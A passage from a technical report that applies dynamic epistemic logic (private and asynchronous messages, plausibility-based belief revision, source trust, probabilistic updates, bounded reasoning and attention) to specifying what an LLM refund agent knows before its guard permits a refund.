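*a* loses its knowledge because it considers the change possible. If S_a led from *arrives* to *nothing* alone, *a* would keep a false belief instead. *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses event models to compute what characters in short stories believe. In one story, John leaves the kitchen, Mary moves the chocolate from the drawer to the table, and John still believes it is in the drawer. That is a reasonable description of John but a poor standard for the refund agent, which would tell the customer to keep waiting if it held a false belief like his. If it recognised its own uncertainty,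 it could look again.

### When everyone knows the event model

Product update treats the event model as common knowledge. In the version where *b* is unsure whether *a* looked, *a* knows that *b* is unsure, *b* knows that *a* knows this, and so on. If *a* does not know whether *b* can see its tool calls, the event model needs separate events for a lookup that *b* sees and one that *b* does not see, and every further uncertainty about who saw what adds more events.

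Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026), in *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs*, argue that private communication conflicts with a similar assumption, that agents know the whole epistemic model. An agent needs this knowledge to work out what another agent believes, because it must consult worlds that it has itself ruled out. But product update applies to the whole model, including the parts that record a private message, so an agent that knows the updated model can find out about the message.

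This leak occurs if a program stores one epistemic model and lets every agent query it, because *b* could then find the pair (01, transit) in that model. The formulas do not show the leak. When *b* assumes that nothing happened, the specification gives *b* exactly the beliefs it should have.

Their repair gives each agent a separate part of the epistemic model. It starts from a goal formula, which states the beliefs that the message should produce, and builds an event model from it. For *a*'s private lookup the goal is B_a ¬r, and the construction has three steps:

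1. Create a starting event that can occur in any world. It is the actual event, and no agent's relation leads to it.
2. Create a new event for each belief operator in the goal. Here there is one, with precondition ¬r, and *a*'s relation leads to it from the starting event and from itself.
3. Create a last event, the sink, that can also occur in any world. All the missing links lead there. Agent *b*'s relation leads to the sink from every event, and *a*'s leads there only from the sink itself.

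A pointed update then combines the two, keeping only the pairs reachable from the actual pair through a chain of links. This also avoids the exponential growth that repeated private messages can cause. In the refund case, seven pairs remain: 01 with the starting event, 01 and 00 with the event for ¬r, and all four original worlds with the sink. Agent *b*'s relation leads only to the four pairs with the sink, which form a copy of the original epistemic model without any trace of the lookup. A program could give *b* access to only those four pairs.

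Schlögl and colleagues prove that the goal always holds after the update and that beliefs unrelated to it do not change. An agent's beliefs become inconsistent only if it had already ruled out the message's content. So if *a* privately reads ¬r and then r, it still ends up believing everything.

Because the lookup is private, no agent considers the actual pair possible, so the guard has to use belief, B_a(r ∧ e), and nothing in the definitions ensures that the belief is true. The method also handles only goals that combine positive beliefs with "and". This excludes "*b* believes that *a* knows whether r", which contains an "or", and "*b* does not know whether *a* looked", which contains a negation. Of the three versions of the lookup, the method therefore covers only the one in which *b* assumes that nothing happened. The paper leaves other kinds of goal and public announcements for future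 work.

### Messages that arrive late

The event models so far combine sending and receiving into one step. *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2025) separates them. In its logic, the environment broadcasts messages that are true when sent, and each agent reads them later, in the order they were sent. An agent considers any history that fits the messages it has read to be possible, but ignores the possibility that it has unread messages.

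This logic suits a shared log whose copies synchronise after a delay. Suppose the warehouse posts ¬r and *a* reads it first. Agent *a* then knows ¬r and considers three histories possible: *b* has not read the message, *b* read it before *a*, or *b* read it after *a*. Agent *b* still assumes that nobody has sent anything. Once *b* reads the message, both agents know ¬r, but neither knows that the other does. This satisfies a rule that requires only K_a ¬r and K_b ¬r, but a rule that requires K_a K_b ¬r needs an acknowledgement.

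Separating sending from reading also solves the ordering problem with messages about knowledge. Suppose the warehouse posts the result e, and the supervisor then posts "the refund agent does not know that the item is eligible" before *a* has read anything. When *a* reads the supervisor's message, it has already read e, so the message is false, and announcing it at that moment would delete every world. In the logic of Balbiani and colleagues, a message must be true when it is sent, not when an agent reads it, so this sequence causes no contradiction. The logic rules out only the sequence in which the supervisor sends the message after *a* has read e.

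Ignoring unread messages makes some conclusions false. After *a* has read ¬r, *b* still concludes that *a* does not know whether the return has arrived. Balbiani and colleagues concede that their operator behaves more like consistent belief than knowledge, although its conclusions are true whenever all the agents know that everyone has read everything. An earlier logic that they discuss lets agents take account of messages they have not yet received, so everything an agent knows is true. But no agent can ever know that another is ignorant of a fact, because the other may since have read a message about it. A supervisor that may send only what it knows could therefore never send the message about the refund agent's ignorance. The 2025 logic also assumes that facts do not change, so it cannot describe a parcel that arrives while a message about it is waiting in the log.

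### Messages that may get lost

Event models also show why an unreliable channel cannot produce common knowledge. Suppose the parcel *has* arrived, *a* has read this, and *b* knows only that *a* looked. Then *a* can tell 11 from 01, but *b* cannot. Now *a* sends *b* the message "the return has arrived". The possible events are *delivered* and *lost*, which both require K_a r, and *unsent*, which can occur in any world. Agent *a* cannot tell *delivered* from *lost*, and *b* cannot tell *lost* from *unsent*.

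If the message arrives, *b* knows r. But there is still a chain of links from the actual pair to one where r is false:

(11, delivered) –*a*– (11, lost) –*b*– (01, unsent)

Common knowledge requires r to be true at the end of every such chain, so C r is false. Now *b* sends an acknowledgement over the same channel, with the corresponding three events, and it arrives too. Agent *a* then knows that *b* knows r, but the chain has only become longer:

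(11, delivered, delivered) –*b*– (11, delivered, lost) –*a*– (11, lost, unsent) –*b*– (01, unsent, unsent)

Each further acknowledgement adds one link to the front of the chain, which still ends at a world where r is false. A public announcement leaves no such chain because its event model has only one event.

Reliable delivery alone would not be enough for common knowledge, because Halpern and Moses show that agents can attain it only in systems that support simultaneous coordinated actions. *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures* (2009) shows similarly that when agents exchange truthful messages within subgroups, common knowledge of a positive formula depends on communication that reaches the whole group at once. A specification should therefore include C r only if *a* and *b* read the result in the same step and both know this.

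For other systems, Halpern and Moses define weaker states of knowledge that agents can attain in many practical cases. These states correspond to actions that agents coordinate eventually or within a fixed time. For example, if every message between *a* and *b* arrives within a minute, the shop can require *a* to close the customer's case within a minute of the payment instead of at the same moment.

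## Results and messages that may be false

Announcements and event models both assume that a reported fact is true. If the report is false, the program deletes the actual world, and no later result can bring it back. A message that may be false, such as a customer's claim that a parcel has arrived, needs a weaker update that keeps every world and changes only how plausible the agent considers each one.

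### Ranking the worlds

A plausibility model is an epistemic model that also ranks the worlds by plausibility for each agent. Baltag and Smets (2008), in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision*, used these models to bring belief revision into dynamic epistemic logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows their account. An agent's ranking compares any two worlds the agent cannot tell apart, and ties are allowed. Every non-empty set of such worlds must have at least one most plausible member, which is always true when there are finitely many worlds.

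| Formula | Reading | True at a world w exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| K_a φ | *a* knows that φ | φ is true at every world that R_a links to w |
| B_a φ | *a* believes that φ | φ is true at the most plausible of those worlds |
| B_a^ψ φ | *a* believes that φ, conditional on ψ | φ is true at the most plausible of those worlds where ψ is true |
| □_a φ | *a* safely believes that φ | φ is true at all of those worlds that are at least as plausible as w, including w itself |

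Agent *a* knows φ exactly when it believes φ conditional on every ψ, and safely believes φ exactly when it believes φ conditional on every *true* ψ. So no new information can overturn knowledge, and only false information can overturn a safe belief, but even true information can overturn a plain belief.

Suppose the shop accepts most items that customers send back. The refund agent starts with the ranking 11, 01 > 10, 00, where worlds separated by a comma are equally plausible. It believes, but does not know, that the item is eligible, and it has no belief either way about whether the return has arrived.

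### Three ways to accept a message

A program can process a message φ in at least three ways:

- The hard update !φ is the announcement from before, and the worlds that remain keep their ranking.
- The lexicographic upgrade ⇑φ places all worlds where φ is true above all worlds where it is false, and keeps the old ranking within each group.
- The conservative upgrade ↑φ moves only the most plausible φ-worlds to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking alone.

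Both upgrades are soft updates. Van Benthem's *Dynamic logic for belief revision* (2007) compares the lexicographic upgrade to a social revolution, in which an underclass becomes the upper class, and the conservative upgrade to co-opting the leaders of the underclass.

After either upgrade with r, world 11 is the most plausible, so *a* believes both r and e. The upgrades order the other worlds differently, which matters if *a* later learns through a hard update that the item is ineligible.

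| Update with r | Ranking afterwards | Ranking after a further !¬e | What *a* then thinks about r |
|---|---|---|---|
| !r | 11 > 10 | 10 | knows r |
| ⇑r | 11 > 10 > 01 > 00 | 10 > 00 | believes r |
| ↑r | 11 > 01 > 10, 00 | 10, 00 | no opinion |

With the conservative upgrade, learning something about eligibility makes *a* stop believing that the parcel has arrived, even though eligibility has no bearing on the parcel. The lexicographic upgrade is better for independent facts.

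Event models can express the same updates if each agent also ranks the events by plausibility. The customer's message becomes two events, *true claim* with precondition r and *false claim* with precondition ¬r, and *a* finds *true claim* more plausible. Baltag and Smets's action-priority update forms pairs of worlds and events as product update does. It ranks the pairs by their events first, and by their worlds only if the events are equally plausible. The result is the ranking in the ⇑r row, and the actual pair is (01, *false claim*). Since each agent has its own ranking of the events, *a* can trust the customer while *b* suspects fraud. The conservative upgrade needs a larger event model, with 2ⁿ events for n agents, because agents may disagree about which φ-worlds are most plausible.

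### The refund case with a mistaken customer

The parcel is still in transit, but the customer writes "it arrived". The program applies ⇑r, which gives the order 11 > 10 > 01 > 00. Agent *a* now believes r ∧ e, so a guard that required only B_a(r ∧ e) would permit the refund. The guard K_a(r ∧ e) blocks it because the other three worlds remain in the model.

More messages of this kind would not help the customer. Van Benthem's axiom for knowledge is [⇑φ]K_a ψ ↔ K_a [⇑φ]ψ. If ψ is about plain facts, the right side reduces to K_a ψ, so a soft update never changes what *a* knows about the parcel or the item.

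Next, *a* calls the warehouse tool, which returns "in transit", and the program applies the hard update !¬r. The update deletes worlds 11 and 10 and leaves 01 > 00. Agent *a* now knows that the return has not arrived and still believes that the item is eligible. If the program had also processed the customer's message as a hard update, no worlds would be left. If the customer then repeats that the parcel has arrived, ⇑r has no effect, because there is no r-world to promote.

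The designer can work out the belief about eligibility in advance. For plain facts, *a* believes φ after a true hard update !ψ exactly when B_a^ψ φ held before it. B_a^¬r e already held after the customer's message, so a true !¬r makes *a* believe e. The same rule covers ⇑ψ if *a* considers ψ possible; otherwise its beliefs stay the same. Van Benthem's printed axiom omits the condition that *a* considers ψ impossible from the second case, as redundant, but a program has to check it. If *a* ranks 01 above 10 and has no other worlds, it believes e, and ⇑r makes it believe ¬e. Under the printed axiom, it would still believe e.

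The program could also treat the warehouse result as soft. Then ⇑¬r gives 01 > 00 > 11 > 10, the beliefs about the parcel and the item are the same as before, and the warehouse can still correct a mistake. One drawback is that the latest message always overrides earlier ones, whoever sent it. Baltag and Smets (2011) give conditions under which a series of upgrades eventually settles on true beliefs, but they assume truthful upgrades, and this customer's message was not truthful. Another drawback is that a shop with only soft sources can never satisfy K_a(r ∧ e), so it would never pay a refund.

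Such a shop needs a different guard. Safe belief can't be false, but the program has no way to evaluate it. With the ranking 11 > 10 > 01 > 00, □_a(r ∧ e) is true if the actual world is 11 and false if it is 10, and *a* cannot tell which is actual. An auditor who later learns what happened could use safe belief. A more practical guard for the program is to require belief in r ∧ e in a second plausibility model, updated only with results from the shop's own systems.

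### Who decides how far to trust a source

The sentence "the return has arrived" does not determine which operator the program should apply. Van Benthem notes that an update may be soft because of how the recipient responds to the signal, not because of the signal itself. Rodenhäuser (2014), in *A Matter of Trust*, builds on this by representing an agent's trust in a source as the operator that the agent applies to what the source says. Trust in this sense varies with the topic. A mathematician may be extremely reliable about mathematics but unreliable about organising daily life. In the shop, the program can apply a hard update when the customer says whether they want a refund or an exchange, and a soft one when the customer says where the parcel is.

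Rodenhäuser also compares sources by whether a report from one makes the same report from the other redundant. In an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, someone who has seen tigers in the Amazon jungle learns nothing more from a tabloid report that they are there, but someone who has only read the tabloid would still learn something from seeing them. Similarly, after the hard update !¬r, the soft update ⇑¬r changes nothing, but after ⇑¬r, the hard update still deletes the worlds where r is true.

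The designer should fix the operator for each source and topic before the run. If the interpreter chose the operator from the wording of each message, a customer could trigger a hard update by writing confidently enough.

### Whether a tool call adds justification

Many agent programs do have a rule of this kind, but it is too simple: they accept whatever a tool returns. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that such programs confuse the route by which a claim arrived with the reasons for believing it. They sort tools into three classes:

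- An *observer* reads the state of the outside world, as a sensor or a database query does.
- A *computation* derives its output deterministically from existing observations, for example by sorting or filtering them.
- A *generator* produces new statements, as a language model does.

Romanchuk and Bondar let a program treat the output of observers and computations as observations, but never the output of generators. In this report's terms, a generator's output should be at most a soft update. A computation's output changes nothing in the specification. If *a* knows the purchase date, today's date and the length of the return period, then according to the logic it already knows whether the period has ended, so the tool's answer deletes no worlds, though it may well help the language model.

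Suppose the shop adds an "order assistant" tool, a second language model that reads the conversation with the customer. It finds the customer's message and returns "the return has arrived". If the program applies every tool result as a hard update, it deletes 01 and 00, and the guard permits the refund once *a* has confirmed that the item is eligible. The program first treated the customer's claim as a soft update, then treated the same claim as a hard update without any new evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. The program can prevent it by classing the assistant as a generator and applying its results only as soft updates, which never change what *a* knows about the parcel.

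Their general argument defines the warrant of a claim as the observations behind it and the inference rules that lead from them to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it adds an observation or a rule whose correctness someone has established independently. Passing a claim through a tool interface adds neither. This part of the argument is convincing, and the order assistant illustrates it.

Romanchuk and Bondar's main theorem, "Inevitable Self-Licensing", shows less than its name suggests. It assumes that the program treats the agent's statements and tool outputs as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets generated statements influence which claims it asserts. In the proof, a language model makes a claim, a tool passes the claim to a second language model, and the program counts the reply as evidence for the claim. This shows that nothing in such a program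 prevents circular support, but not that circular support always occurs. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that treating every tool result as an observation causes trouble only when some of the tools are generators. One statement can also support another of the same type without circularity, as when two witnesses saw an event separately.

Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that a better generator cannot help. This is true almost by definition, because they compare warrants by the observations and rules they contain and not by how often a source is right, so testing the claim requires error rates.

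### A tool with a known error rate

Probabilistic versions of dynamic epistemic logic replace the ranking with numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2009) distinguish three sources of probability:

- The *prior probability* is how likely each world was before the event.
- The *occurrence probability* is how likely the event is in a given world.
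- The *observation probability* is how likely the agent is to observe what it did if that event occurred.

*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea by multiplying the three numbers and rescaling the products so they add up to 1.

Suppose that, after the customer's message, *a* gives r a probability of 80%. The warehouse tool returns the wrong status 5% of the time, and the interpreter misreads the tool's output 2% of the time. The interpreter reports "in transit". There are four ways this could have happened:

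| Where the parcel is | What the tool returned | Prior | Occurrence | Observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrived | "in transit" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.0392 |
| arrived | "arrived" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.0152 |
| in transit | "in transit" | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.1862 |
| in transit | "arrived" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The products add up to 0.2408, and the two rows where the parcel has arrived contribute 0.0544 of that. The probability of r therefore falls from 80% to about 23%. If the interpreter never misread anything, the probability would fall to 17%.

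Probabilities can express distinctions that a ranking cannot. If *a* had started at 99%, the same result from a perfectly read tool would leave r at 84%, whereas ⇑¬r reverses the belief however strong the evidence for it was. A second, independent lookup with the same answer would lower the probability of r from 17% to about 1%. But if the second lookup reads the same stored record, it repeats any error in that record, so the probability should stay at 17%. For plain facts, a second identical soft update has no effect, which is right when the lookup rereads the stored record but wrong when it is independent.

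The same calculation tests the claim about generators. The order assistant sees only the message that *a* has already taken into account. Its answer is therefore equally likely whether or not the parcel has arrived, so the factor cancels and the probability of r stays the same. A better language model would not change this, so Romanchuk and Bondar are right in this case.

Romanchuk and Bondar are wrong when the generator has access to new data. Suppose the tool is a language model that looks at a photograph of the warehouse shelf and answers "not there". If the probability of r again starts at 80%, this answer would lower it to 50% with an error rate of 20%, and to 17% with an error rate of 5%, as the warehouse lookup did. They could reply that the photograph is the observation and that the tool should return it along with the answer. That would be good practice, but someone or something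 still has to read the photograph, and a better reader makes fewer mistakes. A better generator can also help without new data. It might detect that the tracking number in the customer's message belongs to another order, a detail that was lost when the interpreter reduced the message to r.

Error rates cause the same problem for the guard as soft updates. Nasiri and colleagues define knowledge as probability one and prove that multiplying the worlds' probabilities by positive factors never changes what a knowledge-based guard decides. A tool with an error rate above zero leaves every world with some probability, so it can never make K_a(r ∧ e) true. The shop would need a guard with a threshold, such as "the probability of r ∧ e is at least 97%", which Nasiri and colleagues' proofs do not cover. The threshold must apply to the whole condition. If r and e are independent and each has a probability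 of 98%, both pass the threshold separately, but their conjunction has a probability of about 96% and fails.

A designer should also avoid assigning a probability of zero to anything that might be true. A world whose probability falls to zero is effectively deleted, because multiplication can't raise it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another system, by Baltag and Smets, that allows updates on events of probability zero.

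### Postulates for rational revision

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson approached the problem from the other direction in 1985. Instead of defining an operator, they listed eight conditions that any rational revision should meet, now known as the AGM postulates. Four of them carry most of the weight:

| Postulate | What it requires after a revision with φ |
|---|---|
| Success | The agent believes φ. |
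| Inclusion | The agent believes nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and φ. |
| Vacuity | If the old beliefs did not rule out φ, the agent keeps them all and adds φ. |
| Consistency | The agent's beliefs are consistent, unless φ contradicts itself. |

The other four AGM postulates require that the agent believe every logical consequence of its beliefs, that logically equivalent messages have the same effect, and that revising by a conjunction give the same beliefs as revising by one part and then adding the other, if the other part is consistent with the revised beliefs.

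The Moore sentences discussed earlier violate Success because they become false when the agent accepts them. Van Benthem and Smets (2015) point out in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* that Success also lets the latest message override any amount of earlier experience, as in the case where *a* started at 99%. Van Benthem derives Success for soft updates with plain facts, provided that at least one world satisfies the message. When no world does, Success need not hold, which is useful in the refund case because it stops an insistent customer from overriding a fact that *a* knows.

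With that exception, both upgrades satisfy all eight AGM postulates for plain facts. Both also give *a* the same beliefs, because the new top worlds are the φ-worlds that *a* previously found most plausible. Choosing between the upgrades therefore requires postulates about successive revisions, such as the four that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997 and a later one called Independence. Independence requires that *a* still believe p after learning p and then q, unless learning q alone would have made it believe ¬p. The lexicographic upgrade satisfies Independence, but the conservative upgrade violates it when *a* hears that the parcel has arrived and then learns that the item is ineligible.

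Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, extend both sets of postulates to several agents. They use epistemic models without a plausibility ranking, and their postulates mostly constrain beliefs about facts rather than beliefs about other agents' beliefs. They prove that an operator called full-meet revision satisfies all their AGM postulates. If the new fact is compatible with what agent *a* believes, the operator adds it. If not, the operator discards every agent's beliefs and rebuilds them from the new fact alone.

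Full-meet revision satisfies the AGM postulates, which shows how little they guarantee. With it, *a* would no longer believe that the item is eligible after the customer's false message and the warehouse's correction, and *b* would have lost all its beliefs about the order. Thielscher and Son show that the operator violates Independence and Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate, which requires a message to have no effect on the agent's beliefs once a later message contradicts it. The lexicographic upgrade leaves *a* believing e, as if the customer had never written.

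The paper also defines two operators with event models, which leave the other agents' beliefs about facts unchanged. One of them takes each world that *a* considers possible and changes it just enough to make the new fact true. The paper states that this operator satisfies every postulate, but it violates Vacuity in a small case. Suppose *a* considers only 11 and 00 possible, because the shop marks items as eligible when they arrive. If *a* learns r, it should conclude e, as Vacuity requires. The operator instead changes 00 into 10, so *a* considers 11 and 10 possible and does not believe e. It treats the message as if the parcel had just arrived and nothing else had changed. The paper's closing discussion more cautiously states that its operators satisfy most of the postulates but not all.

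The other operator changes worlds only if *a* believed the opposite of the message, and otherwise deletes the links to worlds where the message is false. Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies the AGM postulates, but satisfies Darwiche and Pearl's first two postulates only under extra conditions. However, changing worlds causes a problem here too. Suppose *a* believes that the parcel has not arrived and that the item is eligible exactly if the customer kept the receipt. If *a* revises with "the parcel has arrived" and then adds "the customer kept the receipt", it believes that the item is eligible. If *a* revises with both facts at once, it does not believe this, although one of the AGM postulates on conjunctions requires it to.

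A plausibility ranking avoids these failures because it determines which worlds *a* considers most plausible after a belief turns out to be false. The designer has to supply that ranking before the run, but Thielscher and Son's operators do not use one.

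## What the logic assumes about the agent

The updates described so far rely on assumptions about the agent as well as its sources. They assume that the agent draws every conclusion its information supports, remembers every earlier event, and takes in the whole of each result. Language models do not reliably do any of these. The logic also assumes that the designer has listed every relevant fact in advance. Logicians have relaxed each of these assumptions, but every relaxation has drawbacks.

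### Drawing every conclusion

Suppose the shop treats an item as eligible if its return period is still open (o) and it was not a clearance item (¬c). Agent *a* reads this policy, the delivery date and the product page. It then knows o, ¬c and (o ∧ ¬c) → e, so according to the logic it also knows e. Two principles have this effect:

- (K_a φ ∧ K_a(φ → ψ)) → K_a ψ. An agent knows whatever follows from what it knows.
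- If φ is true in every world of every epistemic model, so is K_a φ. An agent knows every logical truth.

Logicians call this logical omniscience. A language model may have all three premises in its context and still tell the customer that the item is ineligible. Better reasoning would make such errors rarer but not eliminate them, because some conclusions take too much computation for any agent to reach. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* gives the example of an eavesdropper who cannot factor a large number, although its factors follow from the laws of arithmetic.

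One line of work compares several weaker definitions of knowledge, including the first three in this table. The fourth comes from separate work on belief bases.

| Approach | *a* knows or believes φ exactly when | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | φ is true at every world *a* considers possible, and φ is in *a*'s awareness set | the awareness set |
| Algorithmic knowledge | *a*'s algorithm answers "yes" to φ | the algorithm |
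| Impossible worlds | φ is true at every world *a* considers possible, including some that break the laws of logic | the impossible worlds |
| Belief base | φ is on *a*'s list of explicit beliefs | the list |

A designer can put o, ¬c and the policy in agent *a*'s awareness set but leave out e. Agent *a* then knows the premises without knowing the conclusion. If *a* calls a tool that works out eligibility, the program can add e to the set. The tool's answer then changes what *a* knows, whereas an announcement of e would delete no worlds.

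Halpern and Pucella prove that if awareness sets can contain any formulas, no law of knowledge holds in general. If *a* must also consider the actual world possible, the only law is that whatever *a* knows is true. Even K_a(r ∧ e) → K_a r fails, because the set can contain r ∧ e without containing r. The designer has to restore such laws by restricting the sets. A later section describes a system that uses awareness structures.

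Algorithmic knowledge suits cases where the designer can describe how the agent reasons. Security researchers use it to model an attacker who can split messages and decrypt them with known keys, but cannot decrypt them any other way. For the refund agent, the algorithm could be a small program that applies each of the shop's rules once. If the algorithm were the language model itself, anything it answered "yes" to would count as known by definition, so its answers could never fail a conformance check.

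In the refund case, an impossible world would be one where o, ¬c and the policy hold but e is false. Halpern and Pucella recommend such worlds for agents that have not examined the possibilities closely, such as someone who cannot tell whether a large number is prime. Impossible worlds also allow an agent to assign different probabilities to logically equivalent formulas, which awareness sets do not. But it is often unclear which impossible worlds to include.

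Belief bases resemble an agent's context more closely. Lorini and Romero (2019), in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, start with a list of formulas that the agent explicitly believes and calculate the possible worlds from it. The agent's implicit beliefs are the formulas that hold in every world compatible with the list. In the refund case, o, ¬c and the policy are explicit beliefs and e is an implicit one. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) points out that explicit beliefs in this logic are not closed under conjunction. If r and e are separate entries, *a* does not explicitly believe r ∧ e, so the guard should check for each entry separately.

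### Reasoning in steps

None of these definitions describes how *a* derives e from the premises. Smets and Solaki, in *The effort of reasoning*, add operators for applying inference rules, so ⟨ρ⟩φ means that φ holds after the agent applies rule ρ. Each application uses some of the agent's cognitive capacity. In the refund case, *a* needs two steps, one to combine o with ¬c and one to apply the policy. If it has the capacity for only the first, it knows o ∧ ¬c but not e.

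In *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, Solaki, Berto and Smets combine this with a fast process that absorbs new information at once, using the agent's background knowledge. Only the slower work of drawing conclusions uses up the agent's limited capacity. This fits an agent that reads a tool result and then reasons about it in writing. To use the logic as a specification, however, the designer would have to estimate the agent's capacity and how much of it each rule uses, separately for each language model.

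Reasoning about other agents can also have a limit. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) gives each agent a depth, and an agent can know a formula only if its knowledge operators are nested no deeper than that. An announcement of K_b r also lowers an agent's depth by one, while an announcement of r leaves it unchanged. Suppose *a* has depth one and hears that *b* knows the return has arrived. Agent *a* learns r, but its depth falls to zero, so it does not know K_b r. It would need depth two to know both.

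An agent that is too shallow for an announcement misses it, and the others may not know who missed it, which complicates the updates. Arthaud and Rinard tried two simpler versions, but in one, some announcements made agents forget everything they knew, and in the other, shallow agents could learn from what deeper agents had heard.

### Remembering every event

A theorem by van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues (2008), in *Merging Frameworks for Interaction*, states exactly which patterns of knowledge product updates can generate. It concerns histories, which are finite sequences of events like those in a trace. For each agent, some histories look the same as others. The theorem uses five conditions:

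| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Synchronicity | Histories that look the same to an agent contain the same number of events. |
| Perfect recall | If two histories look the same to an agent now, they also looked the same before the latest event. |
| Local no miracles | If an agent cannot tell two events apart after one pair of histories, it cannot tell them apart after any other pair that looks the same to it, provided a chain of the agents' links connects the pairs. |
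| Local bisimulation invariance | If two connected histories agree on the facts and on what everyone knows at every level of nesting, the same events can happen next. |
| Propositional stability | Events do not change facts. |

If a designer fixes an initial epistemic model and the sequences of event models that may follow it, the resulting histories always meet all five conditions. Conversely, product updates can generate any set of histories that meets these conditions, provided that at each length only finitely many histories allow any given event. Propositional stability is needed only because these event models have no postconditions. Bisimulation invariance and the finiteness requirement are unnecessary if the permitted events may vary from world to world.

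Perfect recall and no miracles correspond to the two directions of the reduction axiom for knowledge. Perfect recall ensures that if *a* knew in advance that ψ would hold after an event, it knows ψ afterwards. No miracles ensures the reverse, that *a* can come to know ψ only if it already knew that ψ would hold after every event it cannot distinguish from the one that happened.

An agent that loses an early tool result violates perfect recall. This would happen in the earlier compaction example if the summary that replaces the lookup result were just "customer wants a refund".

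| Stage | If the item is eligible, *a*'s context contains | If it is not, *a*'s context contains | Can *a* tell the histories apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the lookup | "eligible" | "ineligible" | yes |
| after compaction | "customer wants a refund" | "customer wants a refund" | no |

Agent *a* could tell the two histories apart before compaction but cannot afterwards, so no sequence of product updates can generate this pattern. The reduction axiom also fails, because *a* knew before compaction that the item would still be eligible afterwards, but after compaction it does not know e. A specification based on the trace avoids the violation by treating *a* as if it still had the result.

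A designer can imitate forgetting with the method used for stale results, by adding an event that would reverse the value of e and that *a* cannot rule out. The event never happens, but *a* no longer knows e, so the guard blocks the refund until *a* repeats the lookup. Perfect recall still holds formally, because *a*'s ignorance in the specification comes from a possible change in the item's status. With a belief base, the designer can delete e from the list. Both methods need a way to detect which facts each summary has dropped.

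Synchronicity looks just as unrealistic, because if *b* reads a record and nothing appears in *a*'s context, *a* cannot tell the shorter history from the longer one. But Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel, in *The synchronicity of dynamic epistemic logic*, argue that this condition comes from van Benthem and colleagues' translation of updates into histories. In their own translation, an agent cannot tell a history from its continuation if the latest event left the agent's knowledge unchanged. They also describe a version in which the designer states, for each event, which agents notice that time has passed.

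They consider their translation plausible when an outside observer keeps the epistemic model, as the program does here. If the agent itself used the model to reason, it would learn from each update that something had happened. But both translations require perfect recall, because product update can remove uncertainty about earlier events but never add any.

### Noticing everything in a result

An agent that overlooks details can violate the no-miracles condition. Suppose *a* distinguishes "delivered" from "delivered to a neighbour" when its earlier tool results were short, but misses the difference when they were long. If *b* cannot tell whether *a*'s earlier results were short or long, a chain of links connects the two cases, and the condition requires *a* to confuse the messages in both or in neither. The designer can restore the condition by making *a*'s attention one of the facts, so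 that reading a message attentively and reading it inattentively are different events.

Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, develop this idea. Their formula h_a r means that *a* is paying attention to whether r is true. When an event reveals several facts at once, two principles determine what *a* learns:

- *Attentiveness:* if *a* attends to a fact, it learns the fact's true value and that it was paying attention.
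- *Inertia:* if *a* does not attend to a fact, it learns nothing about it.

Suppose one long order record shows both that the parcel is in transit (¬r) and that the item is eligible (e), and *a* attends only to eligibility. Then *a* believes e but has no opinion about r. It also believes that the record does not mention the parcel, and may wrongly believe that it paid attention to everything. After an announcement of ¬r ∧ e, by contrast, *a* would know both facts.

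In another version, agents assume a default value for whatever they miss. Belardinelli and Bolander use this version to explain why many people who count the passes in a video of a ball game believe that no gorilla crossed the scene, although one did. If *a* assumes that a parcel has arrived unless it notices otherwise, it will believe r ∧ e after reading the record. A guard that required only belief would then permit the refund.

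The event models grow quickly, with (1 + 2^m)^n events for n revealed facts and m agents. With two agents, two facts need 25 events and ten facts need almost ten million. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) reduces the number by attaching the conditions on attention to the links between events. Each event then specifies only which facts it reveals, so ten facts need 1,024 events regardless of the number of agents. This logic also lets agents attend to arbitrary formulas, so it can describe a refund agent that reads the warehouse's reports but ignores what *b* says about the same parcel.

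The trace does not record what *a* attends to, so the designer still needs to find that out. If the designer concludes that *a* was inattentive whenever it misses something, no oversight will count as a violation of the specification. The specification will then describe the agent's behaviour accurately, but it cannot serve as a standard for it.

### Meeting a new concept

An epistemic model covers only the facts that the designer has listed, and no update adds another. Suppose *b* writes that the customer has asked the bank to reverse the original payment (a chargeback). If the designer did not list chargebacks, the interpreter has no formula for this message. Here the specification is more limited than the language model, which can take in a new concept from an ordinary sentence.

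Awareness structures partly solve this problem. The designer lists the facts that *a* is unaware of, and *a* is then unaware of every formula containing one of them. When *b*'s message arrives, *a* becomes aware of the chargeback. But Halpern and Pucella stress that such a structure represents the modeller's view, so the designer must have included chargebacks from the start.

A program could instead add the new fact during the run. It would split each world in two, one with a chargeback and one without, and then process *b*'s message. Because this preserves everything *a* knows about r and e, K_a(r ∧ e) can still hold, and the shop may pay a customer who will also get the money back from the bank. To prevent this, someone has to recognise that chargebacks matter and add the condition that there is no chargeback to the guard.

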